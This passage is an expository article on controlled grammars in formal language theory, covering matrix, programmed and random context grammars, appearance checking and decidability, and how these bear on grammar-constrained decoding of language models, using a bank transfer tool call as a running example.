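# Controlled grammars and grammar-constrained language models: which structure can be guaranteed, and where syntax-only control ends

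## Grammars, derivations and how a language model writes

Formal language theory studies sets of strings and the finite systems of rules that describe them. It grew out of the linguist Noam Chomsky's work on English syntax in the 1950s, and formal grammars have been a standard part of programming language definitions since Algol (1957–1960). A controlled grammar is a context-free grammar, the kind most used in computing, with an added restriction on the sequences in which its rules may be applied. Grammar-constrained decoding applies a grammar to a language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time. At each step, the decoder blocks every piece that could not lead to a text the grammar allows. Engineers use it mainly when another program has to read the output, such as a database record or a payment request.

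### Strings, productions and derivations

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of those symbols, and a language is any set of strings over the alphabet. Fitch and Friederici (2012), in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*, take the digits 0 to 9 as an alphabet. Every whole number is then a string over that alphabet, but 1.35 is not, because it contains a decimal point. This definition of a language does not involve speakers or meaning, so the set of all eight-digit dates is a language.

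Most languages of interest are infinite, so they need a finite description, called a grammar, instead of a list. Chomsky (1956), in *Three Models for the Description of Language*, required a grammar to produce all the strings of the language and no others. A grammar uses terminals, which are the symbols of the finished text, and nonterminals, which are placeholders. One of the nonterminals is the start symbol. A production, written with an arrow, is an instruction to replace a placeholder with a string of symbols. In a context-free grammar, the left side of every production is a single nonterminal, so that nonterminal can be replaced regardless of the symbols around it.

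Here is a context-free grammar for bracketed lists of zeros. Its start symbol is L (list), its other nonterminals are I (items) and E (element), and its terminals are the two square brackets, the comma and 0.

- p1: L → [ I ]
- p2: I → E , I
- p3: I → E
- p4: E → 0
- p5: E → L

A derivation is the sequence of productions applied to turn the start symbol into a finished string. The table shows two derivations of [0,0], first in an arbitrary order and then by always rewriting the leftmost nonterminal.

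| Step | Arbitrary order | Production | Leftmost order | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | L | | L | |
| 1 | [I] | p1 | [I] | p1 |
| 2 | [E,I] | p2 | [E,I] | p2 |
| 3 | [E,E] | p3 | [0,I] | p4 |
| 4 | [E,0] | p4 | [0,E] | p3 |
| 5 | [0,0] | p4 | [0,0] | p4 |

Both columns apply the same productions to the same placeholders, and a tree that leaves out the order shows what they share:

```
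      L
    / | \
   [  I  ]
    / | \
   E  ,  I
   |     |
   0     E
         |
         0
```

Chomsky made the same observation about "the man took the book". His small grammar of English derives this sentence in two different orders, and both reduce to the same diagram.

In a strict leftmost derivation, every step must rewrite the leftmost nonterminal present. This restriction excludes no strings in an ordinary context-free grammar. With it, the list of production names, here p1 p2 p4 p3 p4, determines the whole derivation. Without it, the name p4 at step 4 doesn't specify which of the two E's to rewrite. A controlled grammar uses a control language, which is a set of permitted lists of this kind. In a leftmost derivation, everything to the left of the first nonterminal is also final, so once the derivation reaches [0,I], no later step can change the opening "[0,". The text therefore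 grows from left to right, as it does when a language model writes.

Production p5 lets a list contain a list. Applying it to the last E gives [0,L], which can then become [0,[0]]. Lists can be nested to any depth, so these five productions describe infinitely many strings.

A grammar is ambiguous if at least one string has two or more trees or, equivalently, two or more strict leftmost derivations. For example, the grammar with rules N → N − N and N → 1 gives 1−1−1 two trees. One groups the first two numbers, which makes the result −1, and the other groups the last two, which makes it 1. The two columns of the table above share a tree, so they do not make the list grammar ambiguous. Rewriting a grammar often removes the ambiguity. Here, the rules N → N − 1 and N → 1 produce the same strings with one tree each. For a few languages, no unambiguous context-free grammar exists.

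### The four levels of the Chomsky hierarchy

Restricting the shape of productions limits which languages a grammar can describe. In *On certain formal properties of grammars*, Chomsky (1959) studied a sequence of increasingly tight restrictions, now called the Chomsky hierarchy, and showed that each leaves a strictly smaller family of languages. In the table, aⁿ means n copies of a, where n is at least 1.

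| Level | Shape of the productions | Example language |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | One nonterminal becomes a terminal, or a terminal followed by one nonterminal; the start symbol may also vanish | a*: any number of a's, including none |
| Context-free | One nonterminal becomes any string | aⁿbⁿ: some a's, then equally many b's |
| Context-sensitive | One nonterminal becomes a non-empty string, if it has the required neighbours | aⁿbⁿcⁿ: three blocks of equal length |
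| Unrestricted | Any string containing a nonterminal becomes any string | Descriptions of the computer programs that eventually halt |

Regular languages are those that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise. Such a machine cannot recognise aⁿbⁿ, because after enough a's it must be in the same state for two different counts and will then treat both alike. Nested brackets pose the same difficulty, and Chomsky argued that English does too, because "if … then" and "either … or" can enclose one another without limit. The context-free productions S → aSb and S → ab generate aⁿbⁿ because each application adds one a and one matching b.

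Context-free productions cannot generate exactly the strings made of three equal blocks, aⁿbⁿcⁿ. In the derivation tree of a long enough string, some nonterminal appears twice on one branch, so the grammar can repeat the steps between the two occurrences any number of times. Each repetition adds symbols in at most two places, so the three blocks cannot all stay equal. Context-sensitive productions can generate these strings because they can allow a replacement only next to a particular symbol.

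Deciding whether a string belongs to a language generally gets harder as grammars become more expressive. For a context-free grammar, known algorithms take time at most proportional to the cube of the string's length. For context-sensitive grammars, the general problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input's length, and it has no known fast algorithm. For unrestricted grammars, no algorithm can decide membership in every case. This explains why most practical tools use context-free or simpler grammars, and why it is attractive to keep context-free productions and restrict only the order in which they are applied.

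### Tokens and sampling

A language model has no start symbol and no productions. It works with tokens, which Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe as units that may be words, parts of words, punctuation, spaces or fragments of bytes. A model's vocabulary is a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a score z for every token in the list, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

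pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which flattens the distribution when high and sharpens it when low. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-service agent with a toy vocabulary of four tokens, for looking up the order, escalating the case, asking for clarification and denying the request. At temperature 1, scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. The chance of a denial rises to 7.9% at temperature 2 and drops to 0.1% at 0.5.

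The program then draws a token at random, according to these probabilities. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line segment cut into pieces, one per token, each with a length proportional to its token's probability. The program appends the drawn token to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again. This repeats until the program draws a special end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. Deployed models sample this way by default, according to *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026).

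The exponential function is never zero, so every token has a nonzero probability at every step, including tokens that would break the format. Aboulalaâ estimates that the implausible tokens together have perhaps a 3% probability per step. Over 500 tokens, the model is then almost certain to draw at least one of them, and it continues writing from whatever it drew.

Common remedies trim this tail. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, and greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. All three select by probability, which is a poor guide to whether text is well formed. Chomsky made this point in 1956 with "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The sentence is grammatical, but its words had probably never appeared next to each other before, so by that measure it was no more likely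 than the same words in reverse, which are ungrammatical. Trimming can therefore keep a token that breaks the format or remove one that the format needs.

People usually write grammars over characters, whereas most current models assign probabilities to strings of subword tokens, as *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) explains. One character string can correspond to several token strings. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (Geng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three opening brackets in a row, which a tokenizer may encode as one, two or three tokens. A single token can therefore span several terminals of a grammar. The model's probability for a character string is spread over all its encodings, and *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira and colleagues, 2024) shows that counting only the standard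 encoding gives the wrong figure.

### Why asking for a format does not guarantee it

The usual way to get structured text from a model is to ask for it in the prompt. The format is most often JSON, which writes data as named fields with values, and the prompt includes a schema that declares the fields, types and permitted values. Prompting changes the token scores and can make well-formed text very likely, but it does not remove any token from the vocabulary.

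How often a model returns valid JSON when prompted with a schema depends heavily on the model. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) put schemas in the prompts of nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, asked for JSON only, and checked the replies with a program. Of 2,896 first attempts, 2,192 (75.7%) passed. Counting retries, 28.2% of attempts failed, ranging from 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku wrapped all 475 of its first replies in code-block markers, which a strict parser rejects. Without Haiku, the overall failure rate falls to 9.3%.

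Only 48.0% of the wrapped replies in the study were valid once the wrapping was removed. Most of the others exceeded a length limit. In another failure, a GPT-5.6 model was asked to turn a street address into an identifier, under a pattern that required the identifier to start with a letter. It returned "888_7th_avenue", which matches the address but starts with a digit. Retrying helped considerably. With up to three further attempts per stage, 948 of 973 runs finished, and the other 25 produced nothing the next program could use.

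Small models can do far worse. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on mathematics problems with a plain prompt. The models solved a substantial share of the problems, but no answer was both correct and valid JSON. Better prompts closed much of that gap. By contrast, *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a schema and a source text and used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token instead of sampling at random. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, returned valid JSON matching the schema 99.3% of the time.

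Singh and colleagues also compared the field values with the correct ones, and the best model scored only 83.0% on text sources. The measure is strict: it counts "United States" as wrong where the answer key has "American". But some errors were clear. One reply listed a person's occupation as "American country music artist" when the source supported only "country music artist". Any schema validator would accept that reply.

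### A bank assistant and five rules

Suppose a bank's customer types "Send 200 euros to Anna". The bank's assistant is a language model, and it responds with a tool call, a structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments, which an ordinary program then carries out. The tools include a login and a transfer, and the transfer request has three fields:

```
{"to": "ACC-4471", "confirm": "ACC-4471", "amount": 200}
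```

The field "to" holds the recipient's account, and "amount" holds the sum in euros. The field "confirm" repeats the recipient's account, much as a user enters an e-mail address twice on a web form. The bank imposes five rules.

1. The text has the right fields, and their values have the right types.
2. A login call precedes any transfer.
3. The value of "confirm" repeats the value of "to".
4. The amount does not exceed the balance of the customer's account.
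5. The recipient is the one the user meant.

A prompt can state all five rules but can't guarantee that the model will follow them. Grammar-constrained decoding restricts the draw itself by blocking a set of next tokens, called the mask, at each step. How much can such a decoder guarantee, and under what conditions? Would it guarantee more if it could also control which productions may follow which? Which of the bank's rules would still be impossible to verify from the text alone?

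## Controlled grammars: restricting which rules may follow which

Context-free productions cannot generate exactly the strings aⁿbⁿcⁿ, and they also cannot require one part of a text to repeat another part of any length. In the 1960s several researchers tried to overcome such limits without resorting to full context-sensitive grammars. They kept the context-free productions but ruled out some of the derivations. A string belongs to the language of such a controlled grammar if at least one of its derivations is still allowed. *On Some Families of Formal Languages Obtained by Regulated Derivations* (Salomaa, 1970) describes the common idea as a control device that allows only acceptable derivations.

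Dozens of these devices exist, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Regulated rewriting*. They differ mainly in what the control depends on. In regularly controlled, matrix and programmed grammars, it depends on which productions the derivation has already applied. In random context grammars, it depends only on the current string, which must contain certain nonterminals and lack certain others for a production to apply.

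### Control over the order of productions

Seymour Ginsburg and Edwin Spanier introduced control sets on grammars in 1968. A regularly controlled grammar is a context-free grammar with named productions, together with a regular language R over those names. R is called the control language, and each sequence of names in it is a control word. The grammar generates a terminal string if some derivation of that string applies the productions in the order given by a control word.

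The standard example is the copy language, which contains every string ww where w is a non-empty string of a's and b's. The grammar has the start symbol S and two other nonterminals, A and B, which generate the left and right copies of w. The production p0, S → AB, introduces both of them, and each of the other eight productions adds a letter to one copy.

| Effect | Left copy | Right copy |
|---|---|---|
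| adds an a, and the copy can still grow | p1: A → aA | p2: B → aB |
| adds a b, and the copy can still grow | p3: A → bA | p4: B → bB |
| adds a final a | p5: A → a | p6: B → a |
| adds a final b | p7: A → b | p8: B → b |

The control language is

R = p0 {p1p2, p3p4}* {p5p6, p7p8}

The braces offer a choice, and the star allows any number of choices in a row, including none. A derivation must therefore start with p0, continue with any number of the pairs p1p2 and p3p4, and close with either p5p6 or p7p8. The control word p0 p1 p2 p3 p4 p5 p6 produces two copies of aba:

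| Production | Current string |
|---|---|
| start | S |
| p0 | AB |
| p1 | aAB |
| p2 | aAaB |
| p3 | abAaB |
| p4 | abAabB |
| p5 | abaabB |
| p6 | abaaba |

After every complete pair, the letters to the left of A are the same as those between A and B. The closing pair adds the same last letter to both copies and removes both nonterminals. Without R, the same nine productions generate every string of two or more letters, which is a regular language, so the control alone makes the two copies match. A context-free grammar without control can match a string with its mirror image, because the matching pairs nest like brackets, but it cannot match a string with its copy, because those pairs cross.

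The bank's third rule, that "confirm" repeats "to", has this structure if account numbers may have any length.

A control language orders the steps of a derivation, not the symbols of the text. In the example, p1 and p2 are adjacent in the control word, but the a's they add end up three places apart. The string grows alternately at two places, which a strict leftmost derivation would not allow.

Matrix grammars are older. S. Ábrahám introduced them in 1965 for linguistic reasons (Fernau, Kuppusamy and Raman, 2024, *On Computational Completeness of Semi-Conditional Matrix Grammars*). A matrix is a short sequence of productions. A derivation that starts a matrix must apply all of its productions in the given order, and may then use any matrix next. The copy language needs five matrices, which are the blocks of R written as units: (S → AB), (A → aA, B → aB), (A → bA, B → bB), (A → a, B → a)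 and (A → b, B → b).

Daniel Rosenkrantz proposed programmed grammars in his 1967 doctoral thesis and published them in Rosenkrantz (1969), in *Programmed grammars and classes of formal languages*. Each production carries a set of names, its success field, and the next production must come from that set. Zemek (2008), in *Canonical Derivations in Programmed Grammars*, gives this grammar for aⁿbⁿcⁿ:

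| Production | Name | Success field |
|---|---|---|
| S → ABC | r1 | r2, r5 |
| A → aA | r2 | r3 |
| B → bB | r3 | r4 |
| C → cC | r4 | r2, r5 |
| A → a | r5 | r6 |
| B → b | r6 | r7 |
| C → c | r7 | none |

Applying r1 to r7 once each, in order, derives aabbcc:

S ⇒ ABC ⇒ aABC ⇒ aAbBC ⇒ aAbBcC ⇒ aabBcC ⇒ aabbcC ⇒ aabbcc

The derivation has a choice of rules only after r1 and r4, when the string always has the form aᵏA bᵏB cᵏC. If it applies r2, it must then apply r3 and r4, so each block gains one symbol. If it applies r5, it must then apply r6 and r7, so each block gains its last symbol and the derivation ends. Without the success fields, r2 could repeat, and the grammar would also produce strings such as aaaaaaabbcc.

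These three ways of controlling the order have the same power, and translating between them is mostly routine. A matrix grammar is a regularly controlled grammar whose control words are sequences of complete matrices. The success fields of a programmed grammar define a finite-state machine with one state for each production name, so the sequences they permit form a regular language. In the other direction, a matrix grammar can simulate any regular control language by carrying an extra nonterminal that records the state of the machine reading the control word. Each matrix updates that nonterminal and applies one production of the original grammar. Salomaa collected these equalities, which hold whether or not the grammar may use erasing productions (those that replace a nonterminal with the empty string).

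A regular control language can add generative power to context-free grammars, because their derivations can have several nonterminals in the string at once and the control can coordinate them. It adds none to regular grammars, where the string never contains more than one nonterminal and that nonterminal can record the state of the control by itself. Salomaa showed that it adds none to context-sensitive grammars either.

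### Conditions on the current string

A. P. J. van der Walt introduced random context grammars in 1970. Despite the name, nothing in them depends on chance. Each production has two sets of nonterminals, a permitting set and a forbidding set. In the definition used in *Comparison of Two Context-Free Rewriting Systems with Simple Context-Checking Mechanisms* (Masopust, 2010), the production A → x may rewrite an occurrence of A only if every permitting symbol appears elsewhere in the string and no forbidding symbol does. Some authors include the rewritten A in the check, but Masopust proved that this does not change the power of random context grammars.

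In a random context grammar, the permitting symbols may appear anywhere in the string and in any order, whereas context-sensitive rewriting requires them to be directly beside the symbol being rewritten. The condition depends on which nonterminals are present, not on how many there are.

A programmed grammar needs a small memory outside the string, because the current string alone does not determine which productions may apply next. A random context grammar needs no such memory, but the whole string must be checked before every step. The same is true of ordered grammars, in which a production may apply only if no higher-ranked production can. For example, if B → y ranks above A → x, then A → x can apply only when the string contains no B.

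Forbidding sets and rankings both make the use of a production depend on the absence of a symbol. The order-controlled grammars described so far cannot do this, because a production cannot apply when its left-hand symbol is missing, and if the control allows no other production, the derivation fails.

### Appearance checking and the powers of two

Appearance checking removes this limitation. The grammar designates a set F of productions that a derivation may skip when their left-hand symbol does not occur in the current string. If the symbol does occur, the derivation must apply the production. Salomaa called this the checking interpretation of control words. A designated production can therefore test for its left-hand symbol, and it is usually written so that applying it prevents the derivation from succeeding.

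The language of all strings of a's whose length is a power of two, a^(2^m) for m ≥ 0, illustrates the technique. Its grammar has the nonterminals S, A and X. No production rewrites X, so a derivation can never finish once an X enters the string.

| Name | Production | May the derivation skip it? |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | S → AA | no |
| p2 | S → X | yes, if no S is present |
| p3 | A → S | no |
| p4 | A → X | yes, if no A is present |
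| p5 | S → a | no |

R = (p1* p2 p3* p4)* p5*

One round doubles the string. The derivation replaces S's with pairs of A's, tests with p2 that no S remains, turns the A's back into S's, and tests with p4 that no A remains. After any number of rounds, p5 turns the S's into a's. The derivation of aaaa takes two rounds:

| Control word, in pieces | Current string afterwards | What happened |
|---|---|---|
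| start | S | |
| p1 | AA | the only S becomes two A's |
| p2 | AA | no S present, so p2 is skipped |
| p3 p3 | SS | both A's become S's |
| p4 | SS | no A present, so p4 is skipped |
| p1 p1 | AAAA | both S's become pairs of A's |
| p2 | AAAA | skipped |
| p3 p3 p3 p3 | SSSS | all four A's become S's |
| p4 | SSSS | skipped |
| p5 p5 p5 p5 | aaaa | finished |

Suppose the derivation applies p1 to only one of the two S's in the second round, giving AAS. The control language allows p2 next, and p2 can no longer be skipped because an S is present. It turns that S into X, giving AAX. The two A's can still become S's and then a's, but the X remains, so the derivation never produces a finished string. Without the test, AAS could have become SSS and then aaa, whose length is not a power of two.

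Applying p1 too many times also fails. If the derivation attempts p1 a third time after reaching AAAA, there is no S to rewrite and p1 is not in F, so the derivation stops. Each round must therefore apply p1 exactly once for each S. If we empty F and change nothing else, every round either puts an X into the string or halts, and the grammar generates only the single letter a. If we instead delete the two tests from R, the grammar generates every non-empty string of a's.

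Programmed grammars do the same with a failure field, a second set of names attached to each production. If the production's left-hand symbol is present, the derivation rewrites it and continues with the success field. If the symbol is absent, the string stays as it is and the derivation continues with the failure field. Three productions are enough for the powers of two, and the trap symbol becomes unnecessary:

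| Name | Production | Success field | Failure field |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | S → AA | r1 | r2 |
| r2 | A → S | r2 | r1, r3 |
| r3 | S → a | r3 | none |

Here r1 must repeat until no S is left, because only its failure field lists any other rule. For the same reason, r2 must repeat until no A is left.

A random context grammar can reach the same language with forbidding sets alone. The intermediate letters keep the phases of a round apart.

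| Production | Forbidding set |
|---|---|
| S → XX | Y, A |
| X → Y | S |
| Y → S | X |
| S → A | X, Y |
| A → a | S |

In this grammar X is an ordinary working symbol. No X may turn into Y while an S remains, and no Y may turn into S while an X remains, so every symbol has to complete one phase before the next begins. At the end, S becomes a by way of A, because if S could become a directly, one S in SS could turn into a while the other started a new round, and the result would be aaa.

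### The hierarchy

Let M stand for the languages that matrix grammars generate without appearance checking and without erasing productions. Since regularly controlled and programmed grammars have the same power, M describes them as well. The subscript ac adds appearance checking, and the superscript λ, a common symbol for the empty string, adds erasing productions. CF, CS and RE stand for the context-free, context-sensitive and recursively enumerable languages. A language is recursively enumerable if some program can list all its strings, even if no program can recognise every string that is missing. These are the languages that unrestricted grammars generate. With ⊂ meaning "properly contained in", the main theorems are:

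- CF ⊂ M ⊂ M_ac ⊂ CS
- M ⊆ M^λ ⊂ M^λ_ac = RE

The grammar for aⁿbⁿcⁿ shows that M goes beyond the context-free languages. Rosenkrantz showed that non-erasing grammars generate only context-sensitive languages, and that grammars with both appearance checking and erasing productions generate exactly the recursively enumerable languages (RE). Random context grammars with permitting and forbidding sets have the same power as matrix grammars with appearance checking, so they also generate a proper subset of the context-sensitive languages without erasing productions and all of RE with them.

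It is less clear whether erasing productions allow any additional languages to be generated when there is no appearance checking. The inclusion of M in M^λ follows from the definitions. Encyclopedia of Mathematics prints it as proper, but Zemek described the question as unresolved in 2008, eleven years after the latest work on the encyclopedia entry's reading list, so the weaker sign ⊆ is safer. The question does not arise for ordinary context-free grammars, because a standard procedure removes erasing productions without changing the language, apart from the empty string.

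Fernau and colleagues report that matrix grammars with appearance checking can generate every recursively enumerable language with only three nonterminals, provided the matrices may be arbitrarily long. With four nonterminals, only two need to be subject to appearance checking.

### Why testing for absence makes the difference

In 1970 Salomaa compared appearance checking to the jump instructions of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. He expected grammars without it to be considerably weaker, and conjectured that over a one-letter alphabet they generate only regular languages. *Petri Net Algorithms in the Theory of Matrix Grammars* (Hauschildt and Jantzen, 1994) proved the conjecture for grammars with or without erasing productions. These grammars therefore cannot generate the one-letter language whose word lengths are the powers of two. In an infinite regular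 language over one letter, the word lengths eventually follow a repeating pattern, so the gaps between them are bounded, while the gaps between powers of two keep doubling. The languages of square and prime lengths are ruled out for the same reason. All three languages have matrix grammars with appearance checking and no erasing productions, so M is properly contained in M_ac. Even with erasing productions, matrix grammars without appearance checking cannot generate every language in M_ac.

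The proof translates a grammar into a Petri net, a model in which places hold markers and each transition takes a fixed number of markers from certain places and adds a fixed number to others. A transition can fire only if the markers it takes are there. Hauschildt and Jantzen use one place for each symbol of the grammar and one for each state of the machine that reads the control words. Applying A → w removes a marker from the place for A and adds one for every symbol in w. The net does not record the order of the symbols in the string. The proof does not need the order, because a context-free production applies regardless of the neighbouring symbols and a string over one letter is fully described by its length.

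A transition can require a marker to be present but cannot require a place to be empty, so extra markers never prevent a step. In the doubling grammar, a leftover S therefore could not stop a round from ending too early. Without appearance checking, the only test for absence comes at the very end, when the finished string must not contain nonterminals, but doubling needs a test in every round.

With a test for absence, nonterminals can serve as counters. The number of C's in the string is the value of one counter, and the number of D's is the value of another. A production Z → ZC, with Z always present, adds one to the first counter, and the erasing production C → λ subtracts one. To test for zero, the control language includes C → X, which the derivation can skip only if no C remains. The control language then branches on the result, and a derivation that takes the wrong branch gets stuck.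 Two such counters are enough to carry out any computation, although very slowly.

Erasing matters in this construction because it removes the symbols left over from the computation. Without erasing, C has to become a visible letter such as c, and the string never gets shorter. No intermediate string is then longer than the final text, which is why such grammars stay within the context-sensitive languages. Rosenkrantz showed that they nevertheless come close to generating every recursively enumerable language, in a result that Fernau (1994) quotes in *Observations on Grammar and Language Families*. For every recursively enumerable language L, there is a non-erasing programmed grammar with appearance checking that generates L "with tails". This means that a string x belongs to L exactly when the grammar generates x followed by a separator d and some number of c's. The tail is left over from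 the computation, and in general no program can predict from x how long it has to be. In Rosenkrantz's version, each production rewrites the leftmost occurrence of its own left-hand symbol, which is a looser condition than strict leftmost derivation.

Testing for absence does not always bring this much power. Masopust notes that a random context grammar without erasing becomes weaker if it loses either all of its permitting sets or all of its forbidding sets, even though forbidding sets alone are enough to generate the powers of two. In *Accepting Grammars and Systems*, Bordihn and Fernau (1995) proved that a program can always decide whether an ordered grammar generates anything, with or without erasing productions, which no program can do for all recursively enumerable languages. The jump in power comes from combining a test for absence with control over the next step. Ordered grammars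 test for absence through their rankings, but they cannot prescribe what has to happen after a test.

Bordihn and Fernau mainly studied running such grammars backwards, reducing a finished text to the start symbol. Context-free grammars, and matrix and programmed grammars without appearance checking, can describe the same languages in either direction. Direction matters with appearance checking because the left-hand side of a reversed production can be a whole string, so the grammar can test for the absence of strings as well as single symbols. Non-erasing matrix and programmed grammars can then describe every context-sensitive language, which they cannot do in the usual direction.

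### Closure and decision results

A family of languages is closed under an operation if applying the operation to members of the family always gives another member. Closure matters to anyone who builds a specification from parts. For example, the texts that satisfy two separate rules at once form the intersection of two languages. A problem is decidable if some program answers it correctly for every grammar in the family, however long it takes. Membership is the question of whether a grammar generates a given string, and emptiness is the question of whether it generates no strings.

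| Operation or question | Context-free | Control without appearance checking | Appearance checking, no erasing | Appearance checking and erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | closed | closed | closed | closed |
| Concatenation | closed | closed | closed | closed |
| Repetition one or more times | closed | – | closed | closed |
| Intersection with a regular language | closed | closed | closed | closed |
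| Intersection of two members | not closed | not closed | – | closed |
| Complement | not closed | not closed | – | not closed |
| Membership | decidable | decidable | decidable | undecidable |
| Emptiness | decidable | decidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Finiteness | decidable | decidable | undecidable | undecidable |

A dash means that the works named in this section do not settle the question. In 1970, Salomaa, who proved most of the positive closure results for controlled grammars, listed repetition without appearance checking as an open problem.

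Closure under intersection with a regular language is the most useful of the positive results. It lets a designer add any condition that a finite-state machine can check, such as a pattern for dates, without leaving the family. But the family is not closed under intersection of two of its own languages. Intersection, combined with renaming and deleting letters, can build every recursively enumerable language from the context-free languages. Controlled grammars with erasing productions but no appearance checking already allow renaming and deletion. If they also allowed intersection, they would generate every recursively enumerable language, and Hauschildt and Jantzen showed that they do not. The family is not closed under complement either, because union and complement together would give intersection.

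For grammars without appearance checking, the same authors reduced membership to emptiness. A grammar generates the string w exactly when the intersection of its language with {w}, the regular language containing only w, is not empty. Testing emptiness reduces to deciding whether a Petri net can reach a certain arrangement of markers, which known algorithms can do. The authors also gave a procedure for deciding whether a grammar's language has only finitely many strings.

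With appearance checking but no erasing, membership remains decidable, because the intermediate strings are never longer than the given one and only finitely many need examining. Hauschildt and Jantzen show that these languages lie in NP, the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution quickly. Emptiness, the question of whether a grammar generates any string at all, has no such length bound and is undecidable. To prove this, one can take a grammar with erasing productions and have each of them write a new letter instead. The new grammar erases nothing, and it generates some string exactly when the old one does. A program that decided emptiness for non-erasing grammars would therefore decide it for all recursively enumerable languages, which is impossible. This matters for any decoder that needs to know whether an unfinished text still has a valid ending.

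The contrast in the emptiness row also gave the earliest proof that appearance checking adds power. Friedhelm Hinz and Jürgen Dassow published it in 1989, before the result on one-letter languages, and Fernau later corrected a subtle flaw in how they had stated it. Two families of languages can be the same even if emptiness is decidable for the grammars of one and undecidable for those of the other. The difficulty lies in determining the answer from an arbitrary grammar; for any single language, the answer is a fixed yes or no, which a trivial program can print. Fernau instead considered whether a program can decide if a fixed language L shares any string with a given regular language. Without appearance checking, a program can do this for every L in the family by testing whether the intersection is empty. With appearance checking, there is some L for which no program can, so the two families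 differ.

This table may seem to contradict others in the field because the label RC, for random context, is used in two ways. Random context grammars with both permitting and forbidding sets are as powerful as grammars with appearance checking, so emptiness is undecidable for them. But the RC entries in the decision table of Dassow and Gheorghe Păun's 1989 monograph belong with the weaker grammars. Hauschildt and Jantzen filled the six gaps in that table by converting RC grammars into matrix grammars without appearance checking, which cannot work in general if forbidding sets are allowed. Bordihn and Fernau explicitly define RC to mean that all forbidding sets are empty, and add the suffix "ac" for grammars that may use both kinds of set. Masopust, however, writes RC for the full version. A row labelled RC that lists emptiness as decidable therefore almost certainly describes grammars with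 permitting sets only.

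## What control adds when text is derived from left to right

Strict leftmost derivation, which matches the order in which a language model writes, excludes no strings in an ordinary context-free grammar but can exclude nearly all of them in a controlled grammar. Zemek writes that researchers were enthusiastic about controlled grammars until a slight "disillusion" set in, when they found that leftmost derivation limits these grammars to context-free languages. That result depends on how "leftmost" is defined and on the control language being regular.

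### Three leftmost restrictions

Dassow and Păun's monograph distinguishes three restrictions, which the literature numbers 1 to 3. *On the Complexity of Szilard Languages of Regulated Grammars* (Cojocaru and Mäkinen, 2010) gives short definitions that fit matrix, programmed and random context grammars. For programmed grammars, these definitions amount to the following.

- Strict leftmost (type 1): every step rewrites the leftmost nonterminal in the string.
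- Leftmost rewritable (type 2): every step rewrites the leftmost nonterminal that at least one of the currently permitted productions can rewrite.
- Leftmost occurrence (type 3): the derivation picks any permitted production and applies it to the leftmost occurrence of its left-hand symbol.

Zemek compares them on one programmed grammar:

| Production | Name | Success field |
|---|---|---|
| S → XACC | r1 | r2, r3, r4 |
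| A → aAb | r2 | r3 |
| C → cC | r3 | r2, r3, r4 |
| A → ab | r4 | r5 |
| C → c | r5 | r6 |
| C → Y | r6 | r7 |
| X → d | r7 | r8 |
| Y → d | r8 | none |

Every derivation begins with XACC. Under the strict leftmost restriction, the next step would have to rewrite X, but the success field of r1 contains only productions for A and C. The derivation therefore cannot continue, and the grammar generates no strings.

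Under the leftmost rewritable restriction, the derivation may skip X, because no permitted production rewrites it, but not A, which both r2 and r4 can rewrite. It can therefore use r3 only after r2, when r3 is the only permitted production. Each use of r2 adds an a and a b, and the use of r3 that follows adds one c, which gives daⁿbⁿcⁿd. Under the leftmost occurrence restriction, the derivation may use r3 while A can still be rewritten, so it can add extra c's, but only at the first C. With no restriction, it can also rewrite the second C first, so the closing d can appear anywhere among the c's.

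The table lists these outcomes alongside the general theorems. It uses the abbreviations from the previous section's hierarchy, where M and M^λ stand for control without appearance checking.

| Restriction | Language of the example | All grammars, no erasing | All grammars, with erasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict leftmost | empty | CF | CF |
| Leftmost occurrence | daⁿbⁿcᵐd with m ≥ n | more than M, less than CS | more than M^λ; all of RE only with appearance checking |
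| Leftmost rewritable | daⁿbⁿcⁿd | CS | RE |

Zemek takes the theorems in his bachelor's thesis from Fernau's *Regulated Grammars under Leftmost Derivation* (2000). Dassow, Fernau and Păun had studied the same restrictions for matrix grammars in 1999.

Appearance checking makes no difference in the first and last rows. The leftmost rewritable restriction already contains a test for absence: a derivation can use r3 directly after r1 only if no A stands to the left of the C. Unlike ordinary appearance checking, this test depends on position, and it lets grammars without erasing productions generate all the context-sensitive languages. Under the strict leftmost restriction, appearance checking lets a derivation skip a designated production whenever its left-hand symbol is not the leftmost nonterminal, so the test checks only that nonterminal and not the rest of the string.

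Of the three restrictions, only strict leftmost derivation guarantees that everything to the left of the rewritten symbol is final. In Zemek's example, the other two leave X at the front until almost the end of the derivation, so the first letter of the text appears after most of the others.

### The copy language in strict leftmost order

In strict leftmost order, the copy grammar of the previous section gets stuck almost at once:

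| Production | Current string | Leftmost nonterminal |
|---|---|---|
| start | S | S |
| p0: S → AB | AB | A |
| p1: A → aA | aAB | A |
| p2: B → aB | blocked | A |

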